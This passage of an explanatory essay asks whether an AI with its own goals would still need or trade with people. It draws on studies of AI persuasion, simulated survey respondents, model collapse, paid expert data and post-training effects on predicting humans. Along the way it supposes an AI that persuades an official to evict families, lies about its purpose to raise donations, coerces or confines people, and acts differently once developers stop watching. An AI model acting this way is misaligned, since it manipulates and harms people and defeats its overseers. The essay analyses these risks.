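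That study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), includes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

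The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Debaters later received about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The coached debaters still lost by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

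The AI therefore didn't need to understand its listeners better than a good debater does. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) supports this. It compared people with OpenAI's model o3 at persuading others to choose a particular policy, and concluded that models can persuade people without planning around what each of them thinks. Models' weakness at predicting individuals therefore does little to protect people from being steered.

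Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI could change what people do as well as what they think, using 14,779 British adults. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

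People were much less willing to give money or effort. In the first experiment, the AI raised donations from a bonus payment by only 8 pence on average. When people could raise more money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, the AI increased their clicks by only 2.3. It mostly influenced people who already supported the cause. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, so results about opinions may be a poor guide to what people will do.

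In their debating study, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective. But Save the Children is a well-known children's charity. People might give less if an AI asked them to help with its search for prime numbers, unless it lied about the purpose.

These results give little reason to think that persuasion could replace wages for regular work. Someone who signs a petition after a seven-minute chat might still refuse to sweep a floor every night without pay. The petition experiments also took place in surveys that paid people to take part, and the researchers suspect that getting people to engage at all may be the main difficulty. A persuasive AI might still pay lower wages by convincing workers that a low offer was fair or that the job served a good cause.

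Persuasion is probably most useful to an AI when one person's decision controls something worth far more than that person's time. Suppose an AI wants to build a data centre on land where a thousand families live. Buying them out at $300,000 each would cost $300 million. If a single official can order the families to move, the AI might only need to persuade that official. The experiments can't show how often this would work, because the people who signed petitions weren't risking their careers and nobody was arguing the other side. But an AI could try it with many officials at once, and each conversation would cost it very little.

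## Is there anything an AI would want that only people could supply?

An AI has little reason to trade with people if it can build a machine to do the work, take what it wants or talk people into handing it over. It would have more reason if it wanted something only people could provide. The most likely candidates are information about people, new human writing and judgement to train on, and things it valued because a person had made them.

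### When it is worth asking

Suppose an AI wants to stop a good worker from leaving, and can offer her either a later start or free lunches. If it offers the one she wants, she stays, which is worth $100 to the AI. If it offers the other, she leaves. An AI that guesses right with probability p can expect 100p dollars, while an AI that asks her gets the full $100. So

value of asking = L × (1 − p)

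where L is the loss from a wrong guess. An AI that can only toss a coin should give up to $50 for her answer. An AI that guesses right 70% of the time should give up to $30, and one that is right 95% of the time only $5. If asking costs $8 in time and effort, the AI that is right 95% of the time shouldn't bother.

Legibility therefore lowers the $8 cost of asking, because communication is easier, but it also lowers the value of the answer, because the AI can better predict it. An AI that could predict the worker perfectly would never ask her, however cheap asking was. Today's models are poor at predicting individuals, so they still have a reason to ask.

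The formula assumes that she knows what she wants. If her answer is right only with probability r, and the AI simply follows it, asking is worth L × (r − p), which falls to zero once the AI predicts her as well as she predicts herself. Ned Koh, a co-founder of Aaru, which sells simulated survey answers, gave Fortune (2026) an example. The accounting firm Ernst & Young asked 3,600 people in 30 countries about their wealth, and 82% of those who answered one question said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. According to Koh, only 20% to 30% do. Aaru's simulation gave about 40%, which was still too high but much closer. This is a single case, chosen by someone who sells the product, and nobody could have judged either figure without knowing what real people had done.

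### The business of simulated answers

Companies already pay for simulations so that they can ask fewer people. Joon Sung Park, who led the study that simulated 1,052 Americans from interviews, now runs the startup Simile. The pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's digital twins to look for ways to get patients to take their medicine, according to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026). In July 2026 investors put $200 million into Simile and valued it at $2 billion. Simile wants to model all eight billion people on Earth. By its own figures it is 85% to 99% accurate, according to Dina's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026).

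Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people. If it paid them $60 each, as Park's study did, the interviews cost $60,000, and Simile can reuse them for one client after another. But it still needs people, and has added data from a few million more through the polling company Gallup and other partners. Gallup says it wants to learn whether such methods can "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people.

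Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a test with much less flattering results. Pew, which runs opinion polls in the United States, used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate the respondents to three of its own recent surveys. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the real ones by 12 percentage points on average. In the simulation, 97% of Hispanic adults were likely to follow the World Cup, when the real figure was 43%. Nearly half the questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose. Pew has an interest in showing that polls are still necessary, but the simulation's errors are large, and Pew published them for each question.

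Some of the worst errors concerned recent events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the simulated figure was 46% both times. Only 3% of simulated people had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of real ones, so an AI that relied on the simulation to plan a data centre might have underestimated how much the neighbours knew. Even a much better model would miss changes of opinion that happened after its training ended, unless it had newer information.

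An error of 12 points makes a real survey worthwhile only if correcting it could change the decision. Suppose an AI has to choose one of two designs for a million customers, and earns $1 from each customer who prefers the one it picks. In its simulation, 56% prefer design A, but the true figure is equally likely to be 44% or 68%. If the AI picks A without a survey, it earns $560,000 on average. With a survey, it would know when to pick B instead and would earn $620,000 on average, so the survey is worth up to $60,000. If the simulated figure had been 75%, the AI would pick A whether the true figure was 63% or 87%, so the survey would be worth nothing.

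That $60,000 wouldn't support many people. A good survey needs only about 1,000 respondents, so each could get up to $60 and the other 999,000 customers would get nothing. The AI might also learn what it needs from what people buy or post online, without asking or paying them. And its only reason to learn which design people prefer is to sell to them. An AI that didn't need people as customers or workers, and had no reason to fear them, would have little use for their opinions.

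### What happens when models learn from other models

Simulated people are also getting into the records that later models may use to learn about real people. *AI polls are fake polls* describes a news report that said most people trust their doctors and nurses but didn't mention that the "people" were Aaru's language models. It also describes a pollster that added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) reports that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built AI bots that could answer online surveys without being caught by researchers' detection tools.

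Genuine human data might become scarce and valuable. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models get worse when each generation learns from the output of the one before, which they call model collapse. The models first lose information about rare things, and eventually their output bears little resemblance to the original data.

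A simple case shows why rare things disappear first. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds an unusual opinion, and each new model learns from 1,000 answers that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of the answers contains the opinion is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the opinion will be missing from the next model and from any model that learns only from its answers. Even if the opinion survives one round, it could disappear in the next.

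Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. They gave the models a passage about who built medieval church towers. The first model continued with a muddled history of church architecture, but by the fifth generation the text was about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

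Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that language models avoided collapse altogether when the researchers added each generation's output to the existing data and didn't throw the old data away. They also analysed a much simpler kind of model mathematically. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first round, because the newest output is a shrinking part of the whole. The total then stays below

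1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error from the first round, however many rounds there are. Accumulating data worked less well for a program that generated faces. It got worse slowly, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

*Position* argues that the most alarming predictions of collapse rest on an unrealistic assumption, because companies generally keep their old data. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse generally irreversible, but a company that has kept the original data can use it to train a new model. *Position* still treats the loss of rare cases as a real threat. That loss would matter to people with unusual needs, because an AI that never learned about those needs would make them the wrong offers.

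Machine-written text can be useful in moderation. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and machine-written text. When a third of the text was web pages rewritten by another model and the rest was original web text, models reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than with original web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training on the originals, and training only on model-written textbooks gave notably worse results. So developers can make human text go further by adding machine-written text, but in these experiments replacing the human text entirely had no benefit.

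However, the research doesn't show that the data have to come from people. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a collection of simple children's stories, all written by OpenAI's models, as their "real" data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much human data would be enough to guarantee stability, but a footnote explains that "human data" can mean data from any fixed outside source, that is, one that doesn't change along with the AI.

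Checking the AI's output before retraining on it can also prevent collapse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, started with a program that had learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 examples. They retrained it 40 times on its own drawings, using a checker to discard the bad ones, and by the end the digits looked about as good as those from a program that had learned from 60,000 examples. The checker can be a person or a better model, but the program's output gradually comes to reflect the checker's judgment, including any mistakes.

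An AI could use a proof checker to get better at mathematics without involving people, but if it wanted to keep an accurate picture of people, it would eventually have to check that picture against real people. It could still keep all the human text that companies have already collected, and would need more only as people changed or when it wanted to know something nobody had written down.

### What AI companies pay people for

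AI companies pay people for new data, sometimes very well. Recruiters are advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a company that finds experts for AI developers, pays an average of $111 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS. Overall, people who train AI average about $31 an hour, and some say they have earned as little as €3.

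Mercor's customers want expert judgement more than ordinary text. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that a computer can test a program but not whether an advertisement or a financial analysis is any good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write model answers and detailed marking criteria, which can serve as a test.

One of these professionals, Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI took over much of the work. An AI called Melvin interviewed her for Mercor, and she was soon writing questions, ideal answers and criteria for a client whose name she never learned. She enjoyed the work and it paid well, but the project stopped two days after she started and never resumed. The company could evidently recruit her cheaply, which also made it easy to drop her so soon.

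The work may also make itself unnecessary, because a model that has learned from an expert's criteria may need that expert less. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Mercor has bought a company that builds simulated software for AI to practise on, and some researchers think such software could replace human feedback for some tasks. Demand is still strong. Mercor's chief executive says AI companies want three or four times as many experts as he can supply.

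The buyers are companies, not AIs. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, on the same Chinese site). About two-thirds of its revenue goes to the experts, which comes to some $400 million for those six months. AI companies spend this money to sell legal advice, advertisements and analysis to human customers. An AI with its own goals would have the same reason to pay a lawyer only if it had to deal with human courts or clients. An AI that just wanted to find prime numbers would have no use for a lawyer's assessment of its work.

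### Goods that only a person can make

People sometimes pay extra for a hand-woven shawl even when a factory makes an equally warm one for less. One of Grace's readers suggested that an AI trained on human writing might pick up a similar taste for authentic human goods and services. That taste would protect people from competition in a way that ordinary work does not, because even a machine that makes better shawls can't make one that a person wove.

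An AI's taste for things made by people would have to be strong to do people much good. If an AI wanted 1,000 shawls and paid $10,000 for each, it would spend $10 million, enough to give 200 weavers $50,000 each but not to support eight billion people. The AI would have to want a huge variety of human-made things, or care who made them and how well those people lived.

What the AI meant by "authentic" would also matter. If it cared only that people had done the weaving by hand, it could force them to weave. It would have a reason to pay them only if it also valued their having chosen to do the work. Human buyers don't always insist on that choice, and many handmade goods come from people working in terrible conditions.

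### The actress who learns to predict drunks

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* that learning from human writing shouldn't be expected to give an AI such tastes. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar individually. She may become very good at acting drunk without becoming drunk. Being drunk would make her confuse one drunk with another and predict them less well, so training her to predict well would tend to keep her sober.

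They consider the objection that people often predict others by putting themselves in their place. If Alice is angry, a friend can imagine being angry and notice what he would want to do. They reply that this works because people have similar brains. A language model starts out nothing like a person, so it can't use this shortcut and will probably find other ways to predict anger. By the same reasoning, a model could predict exactly how much a collector would pay for a shawl without wanting one.

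This is a good argument against assuming that a model trained to predict people will share their tastes. But drunkenness is an unusually favourable example, because it makes almost any mental work harder. A liking for shawls wouldn't make a model worse at predicting people, so training wouldn't be particularly likely to remove it. The argument therefore shows only that training for prediction doesn't require such a taste, which could still appear for some other reason.

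An AI might want something only people could supply because of its post-training. Developers don't only train the model to predict; they also give it a character to play, and that character might like human things. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the actress analogy to this case. If someone asked the actress to behave like one of the drunks, she still wouldn't feel drunk, and an AI trained to express kind feelings would likewise be performing. They leave open the possibility that deliberate training in humanlike behaviour could make the performer resemble the part, but they think someone needs to argue for it.

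An actress has wishes of her own before she takes a part, and she still has them after the show. A model that has only learned to predict text may have no comparable wishes for a character to cover up. Training it to act in character may also create whatever goals it has, and the simplest way for it to play someone who values human work might be to value human work.

On the other hand, developers can reward only what they can observe. A model that wanted shawls made by people and a model that wanted its developers' approval would both buy those shawls during training. The two models would behave differently once the developers stopped watching, or the AI became too powerful for the developers' approval to matter. We can't tell from the actress analogy which model training would produce.

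An AI doesn't have to feel anything about shawls to trade for them. A weaver can live on the income from an AI that only acts like a customer, as long as it keeps paying her real money. Her risk is that it might stop acting like one when it no longer has to.

### People as something to study

An AI might want to keep people around even if it inherited no human tastes. One suggestion is that a superintelligence would study its own origins to prepare for meeting aliens. Human history is one of the few clues to how intelligent life develops, so even an AI that wanted only to make gold atoms might want to preserve that history. The person who suggested this thinks the subject could occupy an AI for billions of years.

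But an AI could study records or simulations of people, and if it wanted living subjects, one generation might provide enough data. It might also learn more about aliens from other AIs, or from new forms of life created to test its theories, than from people. Each year of studying people would probably teach it less than the last, so it would devote only a tiny part of its resources to them. People could still live on that, since Earth gets so little of the Sun's output. But the AI would have no particular reason to give its subjects good lives, and it might starve some to learn how people had behaved during a famine.

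Elon Musk made a more general version of this argument in 2023, the year he founded the AI company xAI. He said an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out, because they are an interesting part of it. He compared this to chimpanzees, which people could hunt to extinction but are glad to have around.

Curiosity might lead an AI to preserve people, but it might also lead it to take them apart to study them. Scientists curious about chimpanzees kept them in laboratories for decades, and human interest in the animals didn't prevent the destruction of much of their habitat. An AI's curiosity may also fade as its understanding improves, so the AI best able to predict people could find them the least interesting. People keep producing new art, jokes and arguments, though, which might hold its attention for longer.

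Yudkowsky and Soares object to this way of reasoning. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, they say that people tend to start with an outcome they would like, such as an AI that keeps them around, and then think of reasons an AI might want it. They would rather start with what the AI wants and look for the most efficient way to get it. A curious AI wants to learn, and leaving eight billion people free to run their own lives is unlikely to be the best way to use Earth for learning. It could be if the AI most wanted to learn what free people would do next, but Musk would need a reason to expect that kind of curiosity.

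### Preserving people and dealing with them

Zookeepers can look after their animals very well, but like pet owners, they don't need the animals' agreement to anything. An AI that wanted people only as objects of study could keep 10,000 of them in the same way and do without the rest.

A person who can trade can also refuse, so the AI has to offer her something better than what she would get by refusing. Buying authentic goods would count as dealing with people only if the AI cared whether they were willing. An AI that wanted a shawl from a willing weaver would have to leave her free to say no, but one that just liked to watch people weave could keep them captive and give them looms. Paid interviews and expert work are also trade, as long as people can turn them down and the AI can't get the information another way.

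People who had nothing an AI wanted to buy could still be better off being kept by it than trading with it, because they could be fed without having to sell anything, as zoo animals are.

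## Does further training make language models worse at understanding people?

Step 5 of the argument assumes that more capable systems will keep the understanding of people that they got from human text. But developers train a model much more before they sell it, and most of that training rewards helpful or correct answers. People are often neither helpful nor correct, so a model could lose some of what it first learned about them.

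*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this question. It compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the post-trained versions developers made from them.

### Predicting 26 million responses

Binz and colleagues invited researchers to contribute data from psychology experiments and turned it into written transcripts. The collection, Psych-201, covers 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people press E if a word exists and R if it doesn't. One transcript shows a participant correctly pressing R for "bunkpunk" and then wrongly pressing R for "seaplane".

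A model reads the transcript and gives a probability to each possible response before it sees the real one. Its loss for that response is

loss = −ln(p)

where p is the probability it gave to what the person actually did. If the model gave "R" a probability of 80% and the person pressed R, the loss is 0.22. If it gave "R" only 20%, the loss is 1.61. The best model of all was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B, with an average loss of 1.557. That is roughly like giving every real response a probability of 21%.

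The researchers tested three families of openly available models: Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The base model beat its post-trained version in almost every comparison. For each experiment, they divided the gap between the two models' average losses by the standard deviation of the losses, then averaged the results across experiments. The last column below converts this average into the chance that a loss picked at random from the post-trained model would be larger than one picked at random from the base model, assuming losses follow a bell curve. If there were no difference between the models, that chance would be 50%.

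| Post-trained model | Compared with its base model, in standard deviations | How often its loss is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests) | 0.11 worse | 53% |
| Reasoning | 0.14 worse | 54% |
| Vision (trained to handle images too) | 0.07 worse | 52% |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 worse | 51% |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 worse | 51% |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 worse | 54% |
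| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 worse | 55% |
| Centaur, on new tasks | 0.28 better | 42% |

These losses are small, since psychologists usually call even 0.2 standard deviations a small effect. But if some people are much harder to predict than others, the standard deviation is large, and even a noticeable drop in accuracy can come out as a small number.

The gap grew from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5, which may matter more than its size because it suggests that newer post-training methods do more damage. But base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so a new assistant can be further behind its own base model and still predict people at least as well as an older assistant.

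Centaur was also post-trained, but on human behaviour in experiments. It improved by 0.28 on tasks it hadn't trained on, with a standard error of 0.10, so the true gain is plausibly between about 0.1 and 0.5. Whether further training makes a model worse at predicting people evidently depends on what the training rewards.

Adding facts about the participants, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnoses, hardly helped, with effects ranging from 0.02 worse to 0.02 better. The transcripts already contained each person's earlier responses, which may predict their next one better than their age does.

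### Overconfidence is only part of the problem

Post-trained models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, which this way of scoring penalizes heavily. If six out of ten people press R, a model that always gives R a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.85, even though both rate R as the more likely choice.

To check whether overconfidence explained their result, Binz and colleagues counted how often each model's most likely response matched the person's actual response. Post-trained models did worse than base models on this measure too, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People often reason by rules of thumb. The researchers suggest that base models learn these from human writing, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

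### Answering like people and predicting them

This test scores a model on what it would write next in the transcript, without asking it to predict what the participant will do. A chess teacher who never makes beginners' mistakes may still know exactly which mistakes beginners make. Similarly, an AI that wants to hire people has to know how they will answer an offer, even if it would answer differently itself, so the test doesn't quite measure what an AI employer would need.

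*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models two tasks, using 59 questions about the economy from a Pew survey. In the first, a model repeatedly answered each question as a member of the public. In the second, it estimated what percentage of people chose each option. The errors below are the share of answers that would have to change to match the real survey, averaged over the general public and six groups such as Democrats and Protestants.

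| Model | Answering as people: base | Answering as people: post-trained | Estimating percentages: base | Estimating percentages: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Dividing the answers equally among the options would give an error of 0.271. Post-training raised every model's error well above that when the model answered as people, but it made two of the three better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger post-trained model, had an error of 0.142 on the estimates. GPT-4, which forecast survey experiments well for Ashokkumar and colleagues, was also post-trained.

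Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. A post-trained model has learned to play a helpful assistant, so when someone asks it to answer as a Republican, it may produce an assistant's impression of a Republican. The post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same split in GPT-4o. When the model was asked the same survey question 50 times as the same imaginary person, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Combining the answers of many such people gave an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked directly for the percentages.

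They also traced the source of the problem using simpler tasks, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. In OLMo-2, whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, the error rose at every stage of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. Extra pretraining, which doesn't teach a model to follow instructions, did not cause this harm in a version of Qwen2.5 made for programming. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken the effect by applying more or less of the change that post-training had made to a model's internal numbers.

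### Could the estimates just be cautious guesses?

A model can estimate people's opinions well without knowing much about them. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared one model's estimates with real opinions in 66 countries and regions, without telling the model which country to think about. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The match was close because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly across the options, as were the model's estimates.

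When Liu and colleagues did name a country, the models' estimates still matched opinion better overall than the answers models gave as people from that country, mostly because the estimates captured the spread of answers better. The two methods were about equally good at picking the most popular answer, though they picked different answers on 37% of the questions.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas and economic choices, and let post-trained models state their predictions as percentages. Predicting an even split between answers scored 0, and a perfect match with people's answers scored 100. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 and its base version 13.3. That base model came first on Psych-201, so which version looks better depends heavily on how researchers ask. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most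 people agreed but worsened them where people disagreed.

Models also seem to keep some understanding of people's beliefs after post-training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models on whether they could tell what someone with a mistaken belief would think. Larger models did better, while instruction tuning had no significant effect.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) asked models to play students with a particular misunderstanding, and found that knowing about a mistake and continuing to make it are different abilities. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave convincing explanations based on the misunderstanding, but couldn't keep it up once a teacher responded. Their behaviour hardly depended on whether the feedback addressed the mistake, whereas irrelevant advice wouldn't correct a student who really misunderstood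 fractions.

### Predicting people who bargain

Surveys are a poor way to predict how someone will react to a third low offer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tests predictions in settings much closer to that of an AI that wants to trade. The study had 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict each of 10,050 human decisions from what had happened so far. People made these decisions while dividing money, haggling over prices, buying from sellers who might be lying, or playing repeated games of cooperation.

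Base models' predictions matched people's decisions better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In two of the games, bargaining and negotiation, the researchers also told the models to predict what a human would do. Base models' predictions were still better in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. Their advantage was larger for larger models.

But post-trained models did better when there was no history to consider. They did better on the first round of bargaining, by 61 to 32, but worse on later rounds, by 82 to 4. They also did better on one-off games, by 57 to 14, and on choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28. Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people approve of, which works for simple choices, where people mostly do the sensible thing, but fails after several rounds, when they start to retaliate, bluff or hold grudges.

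The researchers argue that the models' knowledge must have survived, since general damage would have made them worse at everything. This rules out general damage from post-training, but the models could still have lost their knowledge of how people retaliate while keeping what they needed for simpler games.

The 105 to 3 result doesn't prove that the models lost knowledge either. The researchers read each prediction from the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, such as "accept" or "reject". The model couldn't think first or state a percentage, and the survey studies suggest that post-training distorts next-word probabilities much more than stated percentages.

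### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had the largest loss on Psych-201. But in one guessing game, reasoning made models more like people. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave players four buttons. One button showed red 90% of the time, and the others showed red half the time. Players pressed buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named the unusual one.

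The 46 people who finished all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, compared with 67.8% for a perfect player. To separate two kinds of mistake, the researchers calculated how often each player would have been right if they had drawn the best conclusion from what they had seen. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing the wrong buttons and 5.8 by drawing the wrong conclusion. Models using extended reasoning lost more from their choice of buttons (5.1 points) than from their conclusions (2.9 points).

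Extended reasoning brought the models closer to people in how they used evidence, with early and late evidence given more equal weight and followed more decisively. But people play this game quite well, so a model that learns to play it better will usually also look more human. This fits the bargaining results, where training for good answers helped with the choices that people make sensibly.

The study also compared 19 open models and found that the type of training explained 86% of the variation in their success, while size explained only 9%. This is weak evidence about drift, because the "base" models all had to answer with a single letter and many had been through instruction tuning. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of training with those of having time to think, and it measures winning rather than resemblance to people. Centaur did little better than chance at this game, so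 its training on human behaviour didn't transfer to every new task.

Reasoning doesn't seem to repair the loss in negotiations. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), groups of five AI agents bargained over regulations for 15 turns, after which an authority would decide anything unresolved. With reasoning switched on, none of 135 negotiations ended in agreement, just as without it. When the agents kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most negotiations ended in agreement. For agents running on a Gemini model, agreements rose from 0 to 43 out of 45.

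The agents could evidently compromise, but only when something prompted them. No people played these scenarios, so nobody knows how many negotiations should have succeeded. Andric notes that similar negotiations held by American government agencies reach full consensus about a third of the time, so the agents with notes probably agreed too often.

Reasoning can help when developers train for realism. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes models trained to imitate users of AI systems. Those that reasoned before responding scored 1.5 to 1.8 points higher than those that didn't on a benchmark of human-like behaviour.

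### Lost knowledge or changed habits

These results could mean that post-training erases some of what a model knew about people, so that it would have to learn it again. Or post-training may only change how the model behaves by default, and a model with a reason to use the knowledge still could. An AI that wanted to trade with people would be much worse off in the first case.

The second explanation fits the survey results well, because the same post-trained model can be bad at answering as people but good at estimating their answers. For bargaining over several rounds, either explanation could be right. The lower accuracy on Psych-201 doesn't show which explanation is right, because it was also measured by having models fill in the next response.

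Researchers could test this directly by giving a post-trained model the bargaining histories, letting it reason, and asking for the percentage chance that each person will accept the next offer. If it predicted as well as its base model, the knowledge had survived. If it didn't, they could train it on a few hundred real decisions and measure how quickly it improved. A model that had only changed how it responds should recover much faster than one that had never learned how people bargain. Centaur's improvement can't distinguish between these cases, because its training data were large enough to teach it new things about people.

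Even a changed habit could be expensive if the AI doesn't notice it. Suppose a job is worth $200 to an AI, and a worker who has already refused two low offers would certainly accept $140. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that she will accept $100, so it expects to gain $90 by offering that and only $60 by offering $140. But workers in her position are annoyed, and only half of them accept $100. Offering it therefore gains the AI an average of $50 per job, $10 less than offering $140 would. The AI could discover this from its records after a few dozen refusals, as long as it kept them and learned from them.

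An AI that has the knowledge also may not use it. Andric cites Cosentino and colleagues, who found that AI negotiators judged the other side accurately but didn't get better deals as a result.

The most capable models don't appear to have lost their ability to predict individuals. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. Claude Opus 5, which has had extensive post-training, came first at predicting individuals, and Centaur came 18th. Given all but one of a person's answers to a 50-question personality survey, Claude predicted the missing answer correctly 49% of the time.

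Centaur did much better at matching whole groups, ranking second. Its answers varied 93% as much as people's, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5. This helps explain how Centaur could improve on Psych-201, which rewards a realistic spread of probabilities, and still be poor at guessing what a particular person would do.

Claude's base model might have done even better. The studies that compare models before and after post-training use open models, because the companies with the strongest systems don't release their base models. Those companies could run the comparison themselves.

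## Would AI that learns without human data still be able to deal with people?

Every model in the studies of post-training first learned from human text. Step 5 of the argument could also fail if developers stop training AI that way. Some researchers want to build AI that learns only from its own experience, and such a system wouldn't pick up an understanding of people as a by-product. The best evidence of how it would deal with people comes from games, because researchers have trained programs to play the same games with and without human examples.

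### Why self-play suits chess better than conversation

Self-play, in which a program learns by competing against copies of itself, works well in chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in a balanced two-player game of this kind, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. The program doesn't need to know how people play, because their mistakes only help it.

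When two players are on the same side, a mistake hurts both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two tiny games. In the competitive one, the AI makes a safe move that should earn it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative one, the AI chooses a path that would earn the pair 8 points if the human followed up perfectly. The human doesn't, and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

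Cooperation also depends on conventions. Drivers can keep to the left or to the right, and either works as long as everyone does the same. Copies of a program will settle on one side more or less by chance, and nothing in their games will tell them which side people use. If there are n separate choices like this, each with two equally good options, the chance that the program matches people on all of them is

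(1/2)ⁿ

Suppose people have settled ten arbitrary choices, each between two equally good options. A program that learns without human data would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching them on all ten. Language consists largely of such choices, since almost any sound could mean "onion". Bakhtin and colleagues say that a program trained from scratch would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computing power wouldn't help, because the program trains with copies of itself and would already understand them perfectly.

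Carroll and colleagues give an example from Hanabi, a card game in which players help each other with hints. Programs that trained together came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no person would immediately understand.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook ran into this problem in 2017 when they taught programs to negotiate. For *Deal or No Deal?*, they collected 5,808 written negotiations in which two people divided up some books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each person, and neither could see the other's values. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

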